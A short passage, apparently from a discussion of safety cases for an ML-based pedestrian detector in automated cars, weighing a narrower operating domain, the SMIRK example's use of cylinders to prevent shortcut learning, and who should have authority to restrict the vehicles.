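Narrowing the ODD reduces what can appear alongside a pedestrian, and it is probably the strongest of these replies. It does not remove the problem, since SMIRK still needed cylinders on its nearly empty roads to prevent a shortcut. The safety case should therefore list the conditions it covers and the findings that would reopen it, such as a cluster of late detections on one kind of street. It should also name someone with the authority to restrict the cars while the team investigates.
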